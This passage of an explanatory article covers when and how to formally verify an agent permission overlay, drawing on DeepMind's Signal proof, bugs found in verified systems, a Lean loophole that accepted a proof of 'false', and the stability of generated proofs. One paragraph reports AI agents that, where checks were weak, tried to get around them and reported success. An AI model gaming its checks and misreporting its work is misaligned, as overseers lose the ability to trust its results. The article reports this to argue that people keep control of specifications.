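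The proof took four weeks of elapsed time, much less than the earlier projects, but outsiders can't tell whether it was cheaper than one by human experts. Infobae's *Google DeepMind usó IA para verificar matemáticamente la seguridad del cifrado* (2026), citing Wired, reports that Google would not disclose the cost. The researchers also had a head start because Signal had already verified smaller portions of its code. It is unclear whether a team with an overlay to protect could get similar results without DeepMind's staff and computing budget.

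### What remains when proofs are cheap

DeepMind's researchers report that most of their effort went into specifications, and write that "once proofs become cheap, the hard question is what to prove". The refund service has the same problem on a small scale, because the shop, not a prover, has to decide whether a delivery charge counts towards the £80.

Assumptions about surrounding software also cause bugs. In 2017, Pedro Fonseca and colleagues examined three distributed systems with machine-checked proofs, including IronFleet, whose style of proof Moon and Varshney follow. They found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results. Eleven were in the code that connects the verified part to the network and the file system, three were in specifications, and two were in the verification tools. They found none in the protocols that the proofs covered, which is good evidence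 that the proofs worked. The researchers' test program for the connecting code could detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

Proofs that take less work can move this boundary outwards, as the Signal proof does by including system calls, but some unproved layer always remains outside it. For the shop, that layer is the bank. The claim that the bank ignores repeated reference numbers comes from the bank's documentation, and the only way to check it is to send the same number twice. A team that has proved its overlay should therefore keep testing, but focus on the interfaces.

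The proof checker can also be misused. The computer-assisted proof in *The rank of 3x3 matrix multiplication over F2 is 23* (2026) relies on a Lean feature that runs a compiled program and accepts its answer without checking each step. Lean doesn't confirm that the compiled program matches the current definitions. In a toy example, the researchers compiled a checker from an outdated definition and got Lean to accept a proof of "false", from which any statement follows. An assessor can ask for a list of the axioms a proof uses, which reveals shortcuts like this one, and rebuild everything from the source files.

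An AI system under pressure to finish a proof may look for such gaps. In one project, agents wrote and verified security software in SPARK, a version of the programming language Ada designed for proof. The prover confirmed 49,280 conditions, and the researchers estimate that supervision cost 20 to 40 times less than for comparable proofs by hand. But where the checks were weak, an agent tried to get around them and reported success. The prover could not detect some defects, so the researchers had to deal with them by comparing outputs with known answers, connecting the software to other programs or reviewing the specifications.

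For this reason, people should control the specification even when agents write everything else. Swarat Chaudhuri of DeepMind told Wired, as quoted by The Indian Express, that he doesn't want a world where "AI is generating the goals and AI is generating the proofs".

### When to move from tests to proof

A team should settle what the agent may do before it tries to prove the overlay's code correct. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) surveyed experts, who ranked permission frameworks for agents third in importance and formal verification of security properties ninth. The ranking is weak evidence, because only slightly more than 20 people took part and one of the paper's authors co-founded a company that sells oversight tools for agents. Settling permissions first still makes sense, because proving that an overlay enforces its permissions is of little use if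 those permissions are wrong.

The decision also depends on how much damage a fault could do. Suppose the bank refuses to pay more than £2,000 a day from the refund account, and staff compare the ledger with the bank's statement every week. A fault in the service can then lose at most £14,000 before someone notices, which is less than the cost of four and a half months of a specialist's time. If agents reduced the work to a few days, the proof could be worth having. If an overlay prevents an agent from erasing a hospital's records, the damage from a fault has no such limit, so far more effort is justified.

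Keeping the part that needs a proof small helps because proofs share definitions. *CompCert4Lean* notes that giving agents separate modules doesn't make their work independent, since one early definition can spread into many later proofs. In the refund service, the check, the recorded total and the payment belong in the part that needs a proof, while the code that writes a polite refusal message can stay outside it.

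Code that changes every week is a poor candidate for proof, because a proof can break even when the program's behaviour stays the same. *How Stable Are LLM-Generated Proofs Under Program Refactoring?* (2026) measured how often proofs survive after a program is reorganised. Proofs from two specialised models survived 59% and 65% of the time on average, across only 31 and 26 tasks. The reference proofs supplied with the tasks survived less often, so the fragility isn't limited to AI-written proofs. Agents can repair many broken proofs, but the team has to run the prover after every change. Signal already did this for a newer part of its protocol, and Cryspen's *Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition* describes checks that run automatically and raise an error when a change breaks an expected invariant.

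Concurrent code is a good reason to move beyond tests early, because the number of possible execution orders grows quickly. Model checking the design is usually the right first step, and it may be enough if the service uses a single database operation for both the check and the update.

The risk of attack matters most in this decision. No honest customer asks for a refund of £21 million, so the overflow fault could sit in the code for years without causing harm. But an attacker who reads the code could find the fault in an afternoon and would need to exploit it only once. The shop can reasonably settle for a proved model, differential tests and a model check of simultaneous calls. A company that sells the same overlay to thousands of shops should prove the code correct, because attackers would gain much more from finding one bad input and the company can spread the cost of a proof over all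 its customers.
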